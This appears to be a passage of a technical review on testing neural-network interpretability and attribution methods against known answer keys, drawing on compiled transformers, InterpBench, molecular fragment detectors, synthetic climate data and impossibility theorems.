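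A transformer processes a sequence of tokens, such as words, letters or DNA bases, and keeps a list of numbers for each position, called the residual stream. Two kinds of layer alternately read from these lists and add to them. Attention layers move information between positions, while multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the numbers at each position separately. RASP, the programming language that Tracr compiles, has one type of instruction for each kind of layer.

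The paper's main example computes, at every position, the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. For the input "xacx", the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. (With the base G in place of x, the same program would track the G content of a DNA strand.) The program first creates a variable, is_x, which is 1 wherever the token is x and 0 elsewhere, and so takes the values 1, 0, 0, 1. It then averages is_x over all positions up to the current one. Tracr compiles the program in six steps:

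1. It draws a graph of what depends on what: the tokens, then is_x, then the fraction.
2. It lists the values that each variable could take. With at most three tokens, the fraction can only be 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 or 1.
3. It translates each instruction separately. The program works out is_x one position at a time, so that instruction becomes an MLP. The average draws on several positions, so it becomes an attention head, one of the parallel units in an attention layer.
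4. It assigns these blocks to layers so that each block comes after the ones it depends on.
5. It reserves separate dimensions of the residual stream for each variable.
6. It writes out the weight matrices.

The compiled model keeps 14 numbers per position: 12 for the input, one for is_x and one for the fraction. It has an attention layer, an MLP, a second attention layer and a second MLP. The first attention layer and the second MLP do nothing, so a circuit method should return the first MLP and the second attention layer. The tester knows what each computes.

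This construction gives the most detailed answer key of any. The key covers the inside of the model as well as the input, and it holds for every input that the program allows. However, someone must be able to write the rule as a RASP program, and the resulting models are unrealistic. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and each variable has its own dimensions, whereas trained networks may represent many features in fewer dimensions (called superposition).

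Lindner and colleagues tried to make their models more realistic by shrinking the residual stream. They froze all the other weights and trained a projection into fewer dimensions so that the smaller model would match the original's final output and its output at every layer. The x-counting model worked about as well with 6 numbers per position as with 14.

A model that sorts numbers also kept almost perfect accuracy after compression, but its layers no longer produced the same outputs as the compiled model's. The average cosine similarity between the two sets of outputs was about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The compiled model stored each number's target position by switching on one of several slots, while the compressed model seemed to store it as a single number. So even this restrictive training changed the computation, and the compiler's record no longer described it exactly.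 Lindner and colleagues advise treating tests on compiled models as a minimum bar for a method.

### Training a network to follow a chosen circuit

In *INTERPBENCH*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) start from compiled programs but train new transformers to carry them out. The compiled model supplies the circuit, and the team decides in advance which head or MLP in the new network will hold each variable. The new network has up to four attention heads per layer, often more than the program needs.

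Training uses pairs of inputs, a base $b$ and a source $s$. Let $H$ be the compiled model and $L$ the network in training. Let $V$ be a variable in the program, $\Pi(V)$ the component of $L$ assigned to it, and $U$ a component with no assignment. Write $L(b;U\leftarrow s)$ for the output on $b$ after activation patching that copies the activation of $U$ from $s$. With $y_b$ for the right answer on $b$ and $\ell$ for a measure of error, the three penalties are

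$$\ell\big(H(b;V\leftarrow s),\,L(b;\Pi(V)\leftarrow s)\big),\qquad \ell\big(y_b,\,L(b;U\leftarrow s)\big),\qquad \ell\big(y_b,\,L(b)\big).$$

The penalty on the left makes the assigned component behave like the variable. For example, if the base is "xacx" and the source is "axaa", the program given the source's is_x values (0, 1, 0, 0) outputs 0, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. The network has to give the same outputs when the source's activations overwrite its is_x component, even though its input is still "xacx".

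The strictness penalty (middle) applies when the model answers incorrectly after the source's activations overwrite an unassigned component. The penalty on the right applies when the model answers incorrectly without any intervention.

Earlier work on interchange intervention training had no strictness penalty, so components outside the supposed circuit could still affect the network's answers. Suppose the rule is $3x+2$ and the network adds the outputs of three components. The assigned one computes $3x+2$, and the others compute $x$ and $-x$. The last two cancel, so the network's answers are right, and overwriting the assigned component has exactly the effect it should have under the rule. But overwriting either of the others alone changes the answer. Gupta and colleagues found components like these when they trained without the strictness penalty.

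InterpBench contains 86 models, and the main evaluation used 16 of them. Training continued until these passed both kinds of intervention test on every held-out example. In later checks, overwriting a component outside the circuit usually changed no answers, and in the worst case changed 9% of them. The weights also look much more like those of an ordinarily trained network than a compiled model's do. For the x-counting task, their distance from the ordinary network's weight distribution was 0.16, compared with 6.87 for the compiled model.

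The answer key is most reliable for the kind of intervention used in training. The team also tried setting components outside the circuit to zero, and doing this to one component in one model changed the answer every time. This can happen because the strictness penalty allows an unassigned component to add the same amount to the output for every input, and setting the component to zero removes that amount.

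Replacing all the components outside the circuit at once with their average activations gave a result that is harder to explain away. The x-counting model then got every answer wrong by at least 0.05, while the models that choose between categories kept 63% to 100% accuracy. Gupta and colleagues point out that such a drastic change can push activations outside their usual range. They also show that 84% of the x-counting answers were within 0.25 of the original, but 0.25 is a large error for a fraction between 0 and 1. They concede that the circuits may not be entirely true when they discuss the zeros.

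The team used the 16 models to compare five methods for finding circuits. ACDC works backwards from the output and removes connections whose replacement makes little difference. Subnetwork probing learns a mask that keeps or drops components, and an edge version does the same for connections. Edge attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of all connections at once, and a variant uses integrated gradients. The team scored each method on how well it ranked the true connections above the others.

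| Method compared with ACDC | Chance that ACDC scores higher | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 0.91 | 0.00006 |
| Subnetwork probing | 0.74 | 0.0004 |
| The same with integrated gradients instead of single slopes | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| Subnetwork probing, edge version | 0.54 | 0.03 |

The table gives the chance that a randomly drawn ACDC score is better than a randomly drawn score from the other method, so 0.5 means no difference. The third row refers to edge attribution patching. ACDC clearly beat two methods. The paper also reports that it did significantly better than the edge version of subnetwork probing, but 0.54 is below the paper's threshold for a small effect.

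An earlier comparison showed no clear difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing, but it relied mostly on circuits that people had found by hand. Such circuits are a doubtful standard because they can omit important parts of the model. For example, one well-known circuit is supposed to explain how GPT-2 small, an early language model, picks the right name to complete a sentence. The circuit leaves out the first MLP because its discoverers did not study that part, yet Gupta and colleagues changed the answer 99.9% of the time by overwriting it.

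The ranking in the table may partly reflect how the team built the models. The team found that the slopes in its networks were very small, possibly because training continued until the networks passed every test. That would put methods that rely on slopes at a disadvantage. Gupta and colleagues describe InterpBench as a worst-case test because they expect a method that fails on such small models to fail on the largest ones too. But a method that failed because of small slopes might still work on larger models.

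### Fine-tuning a rule into a language model

A tester can also continue training an existing language model on examples that follow a planted rule, such as answering "toxic" whenever a compound's description mentions both a nitro group and a molecular weight above 300. Unlike the constructions described so far, this produces a model that can answer written questions about medicine.

A model made in this way is realistic in size and has many abilities besides the planted rule. The tester can guarantee about as much as with planted labels. Held-out examples show which answers the model gives, but the model might respond to the nitro group alone if few examples contain a nitro group and a low weight. No one chooses where in the network the rule will go, either. The tester therefore knows the right answer for claims about which facts in the question matter, but not for claims about circuits.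 The extra training may also leave traces that an ordinary model would not have, and a method could detect those traces instead of the rule.

### Checking the test model before testing the method

Once a model has been trained on planted labels, a tester can check whether it follows the rule. The checks use only inputs and outputs, so they do not depend on any interpretability method.

Random molecules are too easy as negative examples, because most look nothing like the planted fragment. A good set includes *near misses*, which contain most but not all of the fragment. Matuszek and colleagues picked theirs from molecules that lack the fragment but share at least half of its smaller structural features. Even a hand-built network needs to be tested on negative examples, because its designer can make a mistake. For each of the 14 fragments, theirs made no errors on more than 5 million molecules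 without the fragment, including near misses.

*Paired inputs* differ only in the feature that the rule names. If the rule requires an ether, the tester replaces the ether's oxygen with a carbon, and the prediction should change. The tester also needs pairs that keep the ether but differ elsewhere, for which the prediction should not change. McCloskey used an edited molecule in a test of this kind.

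*Shifted data* make a suspected shortcut fail. Suppose half the training molecules bind, and a phenyl ring appears in 90% of those that bind and 10% of those that don't. A network that uses only the ring is right 90% of the time. On a new set with these proportions swapped, its accuracy drops to 10%, while a network that uses the planted rule does as well as before. *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment* (2023) introduced MixMotif, a dataset with an adjustable link between the planted pattern and the rest of the graph. The team deliberately trained a biased network on data with a strong link, then tested whether explanation methods exposed the bias. They had already chosen the methods' settings on an unbiased network, which kept them from tuning the methods to find the bias.

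The tester should also train with several random seeds, because equally accurate networks can rely on different fragments. The published code for *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* repeats the whole experiment ten times by default. In InterpBench, the standard deviation across seeds was about 0 to 1 percentage points for some tasks and 4 to 5 for others. If some networks fail the checks, the tester should discard them before running any interpretability method. Otherwise, the tester may be tempted to keep the networks on which a favoured method did well.

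A network can pass all these checks and still follow a slightly different rule whose answers differ only on molecules nobody tried. The checks also don't test the network's internal steps, so testing a claim about a circuit also requires intervening on the components.

### Scoring an explanation

An attribution method returns a number for each atom, while the answer key only records whether the atom belongs to the planted fragment (the motif). Suppose a molecule has six atoms, and the method gives 0.9 and 0.4 to the two motif atoms and 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 to the other four.

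The *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen motif atom scores higher than a randomly chosen other atom, with ties counting as half. Two motif atoms and four other atoms make $2\times4=8$ pairs. The motif atom with 0.9 scores higher than all four other atoms, and the motif atom with 0.4 scores higher than three of them but lower than the one with 0.5. The AUROC is therefore $7/8$, or 0.875. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and giving every atom the same score gives exactly 0.5.

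To compute *average precision*, we go down the ranking, record at each motif atom the share of atoms so far that belong to the motif, and average these shares. Here the motif atoms rank first and third, where the shares are $1/1$ and $2/3$, so the average precision is $(1+2/3)/2\approx0.83$.

AUROC and average precision can differ widely when the motif is a small part of the molecule. Suppose a molecule has 2 motif atoms and 40 others, and 5 of the others outrank both motif atoms. Each motif atom still outranks 35 of the 40 others, so the AUROC is again 0.875. But the motif atoms rank sixth and seventh, so a chemist who checked the five highest-ranked atoms would miss both, and the average precision is only $(1/6+2/7)/2\approx0.23$.

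Neither measure works for a molecule without the motif, because there are no motif atoms to rank. Proszewska and colleagues therefore use a different check, which Matuszek and colleagues adopted. If there is nothing to find, no atom should stand out. Let $Q_1$ and $Q_3$ be the values that cut off the lowest and highest quarter of the scores. The difference $Q_3-Q_1$ is the interquartile range. The explanation passes if every score lies between

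$$Q_1-1.5\,(Q_3-Q_1)\qquad\text{and}\qquad Q_3+1.5\,(Q_3-Q_1).$$

For nine atoms with scores 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9, the quartiles are 0.2 and 0.4. The limits are $-0.1$ and $0.7$, so the explanation fails because the score of 0.9 is above the upper limit. Multiplying all the scores by ten would not change the result, which is useful because methods use different scales.

If eight atoms score exactly 0 and the ninth scores 0.001, the explanation fails the check because the interquartile range is zero. A method that gives every atom the same score always passes, so passing means little unless the method also ranks atoms well when the motif is present.

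It also assumes that no particular part of the molecule causes the network to answer "no". Proszewska and colleagues argue that a network that searches everywhere for a pattern without finding it should produce nearly uniform scores. That is plausible for a random molecule. In a near miss, however, one wrong atom may stop the network from answering "yes", and a faithful explanation might well highlight that atom. It therefore makes sense to report near misses separately from other molecules without the motif.

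A method can rank the atoms in every molecule perfectly and still give no single cutoff that separates the motif from the rest. Suppose the motif atoms in one molecule score 0.9 and 0.6 and the rest at most 0.5, while in another molecule they score 0.3 and 0.2 and the rest at most 0.1. The AUROC is 1 for both. But a cutoff of 0.55, which is right for the first molecule, misses the whole motif in the second, and a cutoff of 0.15 may include atoms outside the motif in the first. A tester who knows the motif can compute the AUROC without choosing a cutoff, but a chemist looking for an unknown motif has to choose one, so a high AUROC can make a method seem more useful for discovery than it is. The tester can measure this by choosing a cutoff on one set of molecules and counting the errors it produces on another.

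### From rule to score for one functional group

One example is the question "Does this molecule contain a carboxylic acid?" A carboxylic acid group is a carbon with a double bond to one oxygen and a single bond to another oxygen that carries a hydrogen. Aspirin and ibuprofen both have one.

1. **Write the rule so that software can apply it.** The answer key marks the carbon and both oxygens. If a molecule has several acid groups, the key marks all of them. The network's input should include the number of hydrogens on each atom, or the rule will be harder to learn than it needs to be.
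2. **Choose the molecules.** Include plenty of near misses, such as esters (in which a carbon takes the place of the acid's hydrogen), amides, ketones and alcohols. Without alcohols, a network could get by with detecting any oxygen that carries a hydrogen. Match the molecules with and without the acid for size and number of oxygens.
3. **Train ten networks** with different random seeds, and build one network by hand for the same rule.
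4. **Set a pass mark and apply the checks.** Turning ibuprofen into its methyl ester should change the prediction to "no". Adding a carbon at the other end of the molecule should not change it. Swap the proportions of any fragment that often accompanies acids in the training set. Discard the networks that fail.
5. **Run the method next to a scorer that ignores the network.** Giving every oxygen 1 and every other atom 0 yields an AUROC of 0.83 on ibuprofen and 0.73 on aspirin, which has two further oxygens in an ester group. A method that scores 0.8 on these molecules may have done no more than find oxygen. Run the method on an untrained network too.
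6. **Score each molecule separately, then average.** Report the AUROC and average precision for molecules with the acid, the outlier check for near misses and for other molecules without it, and the errors at a cutoff chosen on separate molecules. Give the spread across the trained networks.
7. **Compare the trained networks with the hand-built one.** If the method misses the acid's carbon in both, the method is probably at fault. If it misses the carbon only in the trained networks, they may have learned to do without it, and further edits to that carbon can show whether they have.

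## Do attribution methods find the inputs a model uses?

In tests with a known rule, the best attribution methods usually rank the right inputs near the top. But a method can be almost perfect on one network and no better than chance on another, even when the two networks agree on the class of every molecule. The explanation starts with a climate test in which a formula determines exactly how much credit each input deserves.

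### Sea temperatures with exact answers

Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, built an artificial version of a common task, predicting the climate of one region from sea surface temperatures around the world. Each input is a map of 458 grid cells, and each cell holds an anomaly, the difference between a month's temperature and what is normal for the season. The team generated a million maps, with the same correlations between cells as in real observations. They computed the output as a sum of invented functions, one for each cell:

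$$F(x)=C_1(x_1)+C_2(x_2)+\dots+C_{458}(x_{458}).$$

Each $C_i$ consists of six linear pieces and equals zero when the anomaly is zero. The cells affect the output only through this sum, so cell $i$ contributes exactly $C_i(x_i)$ compared with a map on which every temperature is normal. The cells do not interact, so integrated gradients and the Shapley value would both give the correct answer if applied to $F$ itself.

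The team trained a network on 900,000 of the maps. On the other 100,000, the network explained 99% of the variation in the output, compared with 65% for a linear regression. They correlated each method's scores with the true contributions on every held-out map. The plain gradient (the slope of the output with respect to each input) had an average correlation of almost zero. Gradient times input, integrated gradients and occlusion (setting one cell to zero and recording the change in the output) all averaged about 0.8.

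The plain gradient does badly because it measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in each cell, while the answer key lists how much each cell contributes to the present output. Suppose a cell's function is $C(x)=2x$. The cell contributes $-2$ when it is one degree colder than normal and $+2$ when it is one degree warmer, but the slope is $+2$ both times. Since anomalies are negative about as often as they are positive, the signs of the slopes don't predict the signs of the contributions, and the correlation averages out near zero.

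Multiplying the slope by the anomaly fixes this for a straight line, but not always for a bent one. Suppose the output rises by 2 per degree up to an anomaly of 1, then falls by 1 per degree. At an anomaly of 1.5, the contribution is $2-0.5=1.5$. The slope there is $-1$, so gradient times input gives $-1.5$, which has the wrong sign. Integrated gradients multiplies the anomaly by the average slope between 0 and 1.5, which is 1, and gives the correct 1.5. The plain gradient is still the right choice for a forecaster who wants to know where a little more warming would matter most.

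The better methods reached only 0.8, and most of the shortfall probably comes from the network, which only approximates $F$. On $F$ itself, occlusion would score exactly 1, and so would integrated gradients, apart from the error in approximating its integral. Neighbouring cells are correlated, so a network can predict well while relying on one cell for part of its neighbour's effect. Gradient times input had an average correlation of only about 0.55 on the linear regression, which fits $F$ worse. The true attribution is exact for the function that produced the data, but a method that faithfully described the network could still score below 1.

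One failure does come from the method. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output back through the network one layer at a time and divides it among the neurons that produced it. A popular version follows only positive signals and gives every score the same sign as the prediction. On one map, this version gave the whole Atlantic positive scores, although the true contributions there were negative.

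In *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) studied convolutional networks, which are designed for images. They drew circles and squares on 65-by-65-pixel grids and trained a network to decide which shape covered more area. It classified more than 99% of 50,000 held-out images correctly. Compared with a blank image, every circle pixel is evidence for "circles" and every square pixel is evidence against it, so a good attribution method has to separate the two.

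The team reports that some methods cannot distinguish the two. It also describes gradient shattering, in which the slopes of a deep network become noisy, and methods that ignore any input with a value of zero because they multiply by the input. Ignoring zeros is harmless if zero means that nothing is there, but a forecast may depend on a temperature of 0 °C.

### What trained networks reveal about molecules

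McCloskey's test with an invented protein became the template for similar tests in chemistry, and the group's 2019 paper provided a dataset of about 12,000 molecules for detecting benzene rings. *Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks* (2020), by Sanchez-Lengeling, Wei and colleagues, introduced tasks with more than one fragment, such as fluoride together with a carbonyl group (a carbon with a double bond to oxygen). These datasets gave researchers a shared standard, but Matuszek and colleagues point out that networks trained on them aren't guaranteed to use the intended fragments.

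B-XAIC, the benchmark by Proszewska and colleagues, is larger and includes more direct checks of the networks. It contains 50,000 molecules from ChEMBL, a public database of drug-like molecules. Three of its seven tasks are to detect individual atoms of boron, phosphorus, or any of four halogens. Two are to detect larger structures, either indole (a benzene ring fused to a five-membered ring containing nitrogen) or any of 480 patterns that often cause false positives in laboratory screening. The last two are to determine whether a molecule has more than four rings, and whether it has a ring of more than six atoms.

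The team tested whether the best type of network used the intended atoms by replacing those atoms with carbon and keeping the original labels. The F1 score, which combines missed detections and false alarms and is 100 for a perfect detector, fell from almost 100 to below 1 on the single-atom tasks and from 99 to 9 for indole. For the screening patterns it fell only from 94 to 40, so those networks still recognised many of the altered molecules. A method that scores badly on the screening patterns may therefore be correctly identifying something the network uses that is outside the answer key. The team did not run this check on the ring tasks.

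The table gives average scores over the seven tasks for some of the methods. For molecules with the pattern, the score is the AUROC, where 0.5 is chance. For molecules without it, the score is the share in which no atom is an outlier.

| Method | With the pattern | Without the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| Plain gradient | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.85 | 0.39 |
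| Shapley value sampling | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| Deconvolution | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| PGM-Explainer | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| SubgraphX | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.67 | 0.68 |

Guided backpropagation and deconvolution modify the gradient by changing how signals flow back through the network. PGM-Explainer fits a statistical model of how the prediction depends on the atoms. SubgraphX searches for an influential connected piece of the molecule, and GNNExplainer learns which atoms and bonds it can hide without changing the prediction.

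Proszewska and colleagues identify three kinds of failure. Most gradient-based methods are good at locating a pattern, but they also highlight atoms in molecules that do not contain it. A chemist who didn't know the rule would see highlighted atoms whether or not the pattern was present. Scores for atoms and bonds can also contradict each other. Deconvolution passed the outlier check for atoms in 79% of molecules without the pattern, but for bonds in only 38%. Finally, the GraphMask method gives scores close to 0 or 1, so moving the cutoff may hardly change which atoms it selects.

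It is hard to tell how much of this is due to the methods and how much to the networks. The team compared several types of network, and on the indole and ring tasks, explanations tended to score higher for the more accurate types, with a correlation of 0.93 for counting rings. We would expect this if some low scores came from badly trained networks. Restricting the test to correctly classified molecules hardly changed the results for the best type of network, but a network can give a correct answer for the wrong reason. Matuszek and colleagues avoided the problem by not training their networks.

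### Logic gates built from message passing

In WOMBAT's hand-set detectors, as in other graph networks, every atom repeatedly receives messages from its neighbours. Let $x_i$ describe the sending atom, $x_j$ the receiving atom and $e_{ij}$ the bond between them. The message is

$$m_{ij}=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i^{\top}W_{\text{from}})\odot\mathrm{ReLU}(x_j^{\top}W_{\text{to}})\odot\mathrm{ReLU}(e_{ij}^{\top}W_e),$$

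where $\mathrm{ReLU}(u)=\max(u,0)$ and $\odot$ multiplies the lists entry by entry. At the start, $x_i$ is a list of zeros and ones that records the element and its number of hydrogens. The designer chooses weights that make a factor zero when the sender, the receiver or the bond is of the wrong kind. One wrong part makes the product zero, so the message is a logical AND.

The receiving atom adds up its messages, adds a constant called a bias, and applies ReLU again. The bias sets how many neighbours must match for the result to be positive. With a bias of $-2$, a nitrogen with three carbon neighbours gets the value $3-2=1$, while a nitrogen with two gets 0.

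The aldehyde detector needs one round of messages. An aldehyde contains a carbon with one hydrogen, a double bond to an oxygen and a single bond to another atom. The network computes two features for each atom. $A$ is positive for a carbon with one hydrogen and a double bond to oxygen, and $B$ is positive for a carbon with one hydrogen and a single bond to any other atom. The product $AB$ is positive only if both conditions hold. In acetone, the carbon next to the oxygen has no hydrogen, so $AB=0$. For larger fragments, the network combines the features of neighbouring atoms over more rounds, up to seven.

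The network then has to turn one value per atom into one answer for the molecule, a step called the readout. Let $p_v$ be the product of the final features of atom $v$. Matuszek and colleagues built every detector with two different readouts:

$$r_1=\max_v\,p_v,\qquad r_2=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(1-\prod_v\mathrm{ReLU}(1-p_v)\Big).$$

Both readouts work as a logical OR, because the answer is "yes" if any atom matches. The maximum readout, $r_1$, takes the largest value. The capped readout, $r_2$, computes the OR as "not every atom fails to match", using a product with one factor per atom. If $p_v$ is 1 or more for any atom, that atom's factor is 0, so the product is 0 and the output is 1. If no atom matches, every factor is 1 and the output is 0.

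With either readout, the detectors made no mistakes on the validation molecules, which came from the public database PubChem. But the number of molecules containing a given fragment ranged from 24 to 5 million, so for the rarest fragments the evidence that a detector never misses is weak. The team did not formally prove that the networks are correct. They also left out fragments that contain rings, because standard message passing cannot detect some of them.

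### Seven methods on networks with known rules

The table shows the average AUROC over the 14 fragments. PGExplainer, which does not appear in the previous table, trains a small network to score each bond from the final activations of the two atoms it joins.

| Method | Maximum readout ($r_1$) | Capped readout ($r_2$) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.971 | 0.999 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.987 | 0.989 |
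| SubgraphX | 0.899 | 0.894 |
| Gradient times input | 0.971 | 0.500 |
| Plain gradient | 0.972 | 0.500 |
| PGExplainer | 0.536 | 0.536 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.534 | 0.536 |

Shapley value sampling scored near the top with both readouts but often misranked an atom. For the largest fragment, it ranked every atom correctly in only 3 of 22 molecules. Its results improved when the team drew more samples, so much of the error came from sampling too little.

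PGExplainer failed because most atoms in these networks end with activations of zero, even inside the fragment, so it receives the same input for many relevant and irrelevant bonds. It is less clear why GNNExplainer failed. The team tried 50,000 random combinations of settings on one molecule with a simple fragment, and none found the fragment.

The plain gradient dropped from 0.972 to exactly 0.5 when the readout changed, although the networks still gave the same classifications. The slope of the capped readout with respect to the value of one atom $u$ explains why. For a molecule that contains the fragment, it is

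$$\frac{\partial r_2}{\partial p_u}=\mathbf 1[p_u<1]\prod_{v\ne u}\mathrm{ReLU}(1-p_v),$$

where $\mathbf 1[p_u<1]$ is 1 if $p_u$ is below 1 and 0 otherwise. Take a molecule with one aldehyde, whose carbon $c$ has $p_c=1$.

1. For every atom other than $c$, the product includes the factor $1-p_c=0$, so the slope is zero.
2. For $c$ itself, $p_c$ is not below 1, so the slope is zero too.
3. To get the slope for an input, the chain rule multiplies by these zeros. Every input of every atom therefore scores zero.

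With all the atoms tied, the AUROC is 0.5. The second step depends on a convention for the slope at exactly $p_c=1$, where the function has a corner. The slope is 1 below that point and 0 above it, and common software uses 0 at the corner.

The maximum readout has no cap, so its gradient does not fall to zero. But the gradient reaches only one matching atom. In a molecule with two aldehydes, gradient-based methods therefore credit only one, which keeps them below a perfect score.

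Integrated gradients handles the cap because it adds up slopes along the path from zero to the actual input. At a fraction $\alpha$ of the path, each of the three factors in an aldehyde message equals $\alpha$, so $A=B=\alpha^3$ and $p_c=\alpha^6$. The output therefore stays below its cap until $\alpha=1$, and the slopes along the way are not zero. For 11 of the 14 fragments, integrated gradients ranked the atoms perfectly in every molecule tested.

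### Credit for an atom that changes nothing

The same path can also cause errors. In one molecule, integrated gradients gave a carbon outside the fragment more credit than an NH₂ group inside it. But when Matuszek and colleagues kept the rest of the molecule in place and varied that carbon from fully absent to fully present, the capped output stayed at 1.

A small invented example shows how this can happen. Let $a$ be an atom of the fragment and $b$ an outside atom that strengthens a signal which is already strong enough:

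$$p=a(1+b),\qquad \text{output}=\min(1,p).$$

The capped readout reduces to this minimum when only one atom matters. In a real molecule, each atom is either present or absent, so $a$ and $b$ are each 0 or 1. The output then equals $a$, whatever the value of $b$.

Integrated gradients increases both inputs together, so $a=b=\alpha$ and $p=\alpha+\alpha^2$. This reaches the cap of 1 at $\alpha\approx0.618$. Until then, the slope with respect to $b$ is $\alpha$, and $b$ collects

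$$\int_0^{0.618}\alpha\,d\alpha\approx0.19.$$

The remaining 0.81 goes to $a$. The credit for $b$ comes entirely from molecules with fractions of atoms, which do not exist. The Shapley value switches each atom fully on or off and gives $b$ zero. Without the cap, adding $b$ would raise the output from 1 to 2. In the real case, the stray carbon also raised the output under the maximum readout, while the cap hid its effect.

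For another fragment, integrated gradients misranked atoms in 173 of 1,137 molecules, about 15%. The team traced one case to a nitrogen with four carbon neighbours, one of them outside the fragment. Along the path, the feature that detects four carbons equals $\mathrm{ReLU}(4\alpha^3-3)$. It is positive above $\alpha\approx0.91$, where a slightly stronger signal from the outside carbon increases it. Later layers pass this increase on to the output.

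Whether this is an error depends on what the explanation is supposed to describe. The network has one set of features for nitrogens with three carbon neighbours and another for nitrogens with four, and the outside carbon determines which set applies. Removing the carbon completely leaves the prediction unchanged, but removing it partly makes the output drop to 0. Crediting the carbon is wrong as a description of which atoms the prediction needs, but less clearly wrong as a description of the computation, which does use the carbon.

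Matuszek and colleagues then built a second aldehyde detector to make the problem worse. Its first layer computes the aldehyde features and an extra feature, $C$, which is positive for any atom with a neighbour. Four more layers pass the features on, but only for atoms that have a neighbour with a positive $C$. Every bonded atom meets this condition, so the extra layers never change the answer for a real molecule.

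Along the path of integrated gradients, however, $C$ has fractional values, and each layer multiplies an atom's features by values from its neighbours, so credit spreads outwards from the aldehyde one layer at a time. Integrated gradients ranked all atoms perfectly in every molecule for the original detector, but in only 7.6% of molecules for the new one. The average AUROC was still 0.97, so a tester who looked only at the average might not notice the problem. Integrated gradients depends only on the function a network computes, not on its implementation. The two networks compute functions that differ only on impossible molecules.

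Rewriting the model can just as easily improve or worsen PGExplainer's results. It was right every time on one rewritten aldehyde detector, but perfect for only 5% of molecules on another, which moves the final signal from the aldehyde carbon to its neighbours.

Matuszek and colleagues strongly caution against using WOMBAT mainly as a leaderboard or to declare one method better than another, because the choice of weights can determine which method wins. Researchers can use the benchmark to prove that a failure can happen and to trace its cause, but not to estimate how often the failure occurs in trained networks.

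### A limit that better software cannot remove

Certain attribution scores cannot answer some questions even without sampling errors or awkward weights. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers someone who has a score for one input and wants to know how the model behaves when that input changes a little, such as whether raising it would increase the output or whether the output responds to it at all.

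The theorem covers methods that are both *complete* and *linear*. A complete method's scores add up to the model's output minus the baseline output. When a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, a linear method gives each input the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. Integrated gradients and the common version of the Shapley value have both properties.

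The theorem also requires a class of models rich enough that, for any behaviour close to the input in question, it contains models that behave that way there and consist of two straight pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this condition. The baseline must also put some weight outside the small region that the question is about.

Four functions of a single input illustrate the idea, with the input set to 2 and the baseline to 0. Because there is only one input, completeness requires its score to equal $f(2)-f(0)$.

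| Model | $f(0)$ | $f(2)$ | Score | Slope at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\lvert x-1\rvert$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $2-\lvert x-1\rvert$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| $1$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $5\min(x,1)$ | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The score is 0 for a model that is rising at 2, one that is falling there and one that is constant. The last model, like the constant one, is flat around 2, but its score is 5, and replacing the 5 in its formula with another number can produce any score. The score depends on the model's values at two distant points, and a flexible model can bend between them without changing the score. The argument extends to many inputs if we use a model that ignores all but one of them, because linearity keeps the score the same.

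Now suppose that someone uses the score to decide whether a model is rising or falling. The *specificity* of their test is the chance of recognising a rising model, and the *sensitivity* is the chance of recognising a falling one, each for the least favourable model. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}.$$

Tossing a coin achieves equality, so the score alone cannot guarantee better results than guessing for every model in the class. This is a worst-case result, and some scores from trained networks may still be useful.

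The team therefore also tested trained networks, using five tabular and three image datasets. For each dataset they trained ten networks, picked 20 examples, varied one input at a time and checked whether the scores predicted the effect. Shapley values and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost all cases. The plain gradient and two other local methods did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was near chance on images. The problem therefore occurs in ordinary trained networks as well as in specially constructed functions.

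This is consistent with the good results for integrated gradients on molecules and sea temperatures. A score of 0 for $|x-1|$ is the correct difference between the outputs at 2 and 0. In WOMBAT, the alternative to a present atom is an absent one, which is also the baseline, so the test uses the kind of comparison that the scores are designed to measure. On the artificial climate maps, a score for the Pacific can correctly show how much its warmth has added to the output, but a forecaster can't use it to tell whether more warmth would add anything. The theorem also does not rule out using the plain gradient to predict the effects of sufficiently small changes, and the difficulty disappears for linear models.

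Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users first define exactly what they want to know and then query the model directly. To find out whether an output responds to an input within a certain range, one can try random values in that range and see whether the output moves. Let $\delta$ be the width of the range, $\varepsilon$ the smallest change that matters, and $L$ the steepest slope that the model can have. A bump of height $\varepsilon$ cannot be arbitrarily narrow if its sides have a limited slope, so each random query has a reasonable chance of hitting it. With $n$ queries, the test never raises a false alarm, and its sensitivity is

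$$1-\Big(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^n.$$

If the fraction is 0.1, 22 queries are enough to find the effect 90% of the time. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that have to change together. In the paper's example, testing ten pixels of a watermark takes about 20,000 queries.

Running the model on McCloskey's edited molecule was a direct query of this kind, although the attribution scores had helped in choosing which of the many possible edits to try.

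### What carries over to other networks

The difference between sensitivity and contribution is algebraic, so it applies in every field, but how much it matters depends on how the inputs are coded. A temperature anomaly can be negative, and its sign determines the sign of its contribution. In WOMBAT, the inputs are zeros and ones, and the team sums the absolute scores for each atom. Multiplying a slope by 1 leaves it unchanged, and taking the absolute value removes the sign. This helps explain why the plain gradient was useless on the climate maps but did as well as integrated gradients on molecules under the maximum readout.

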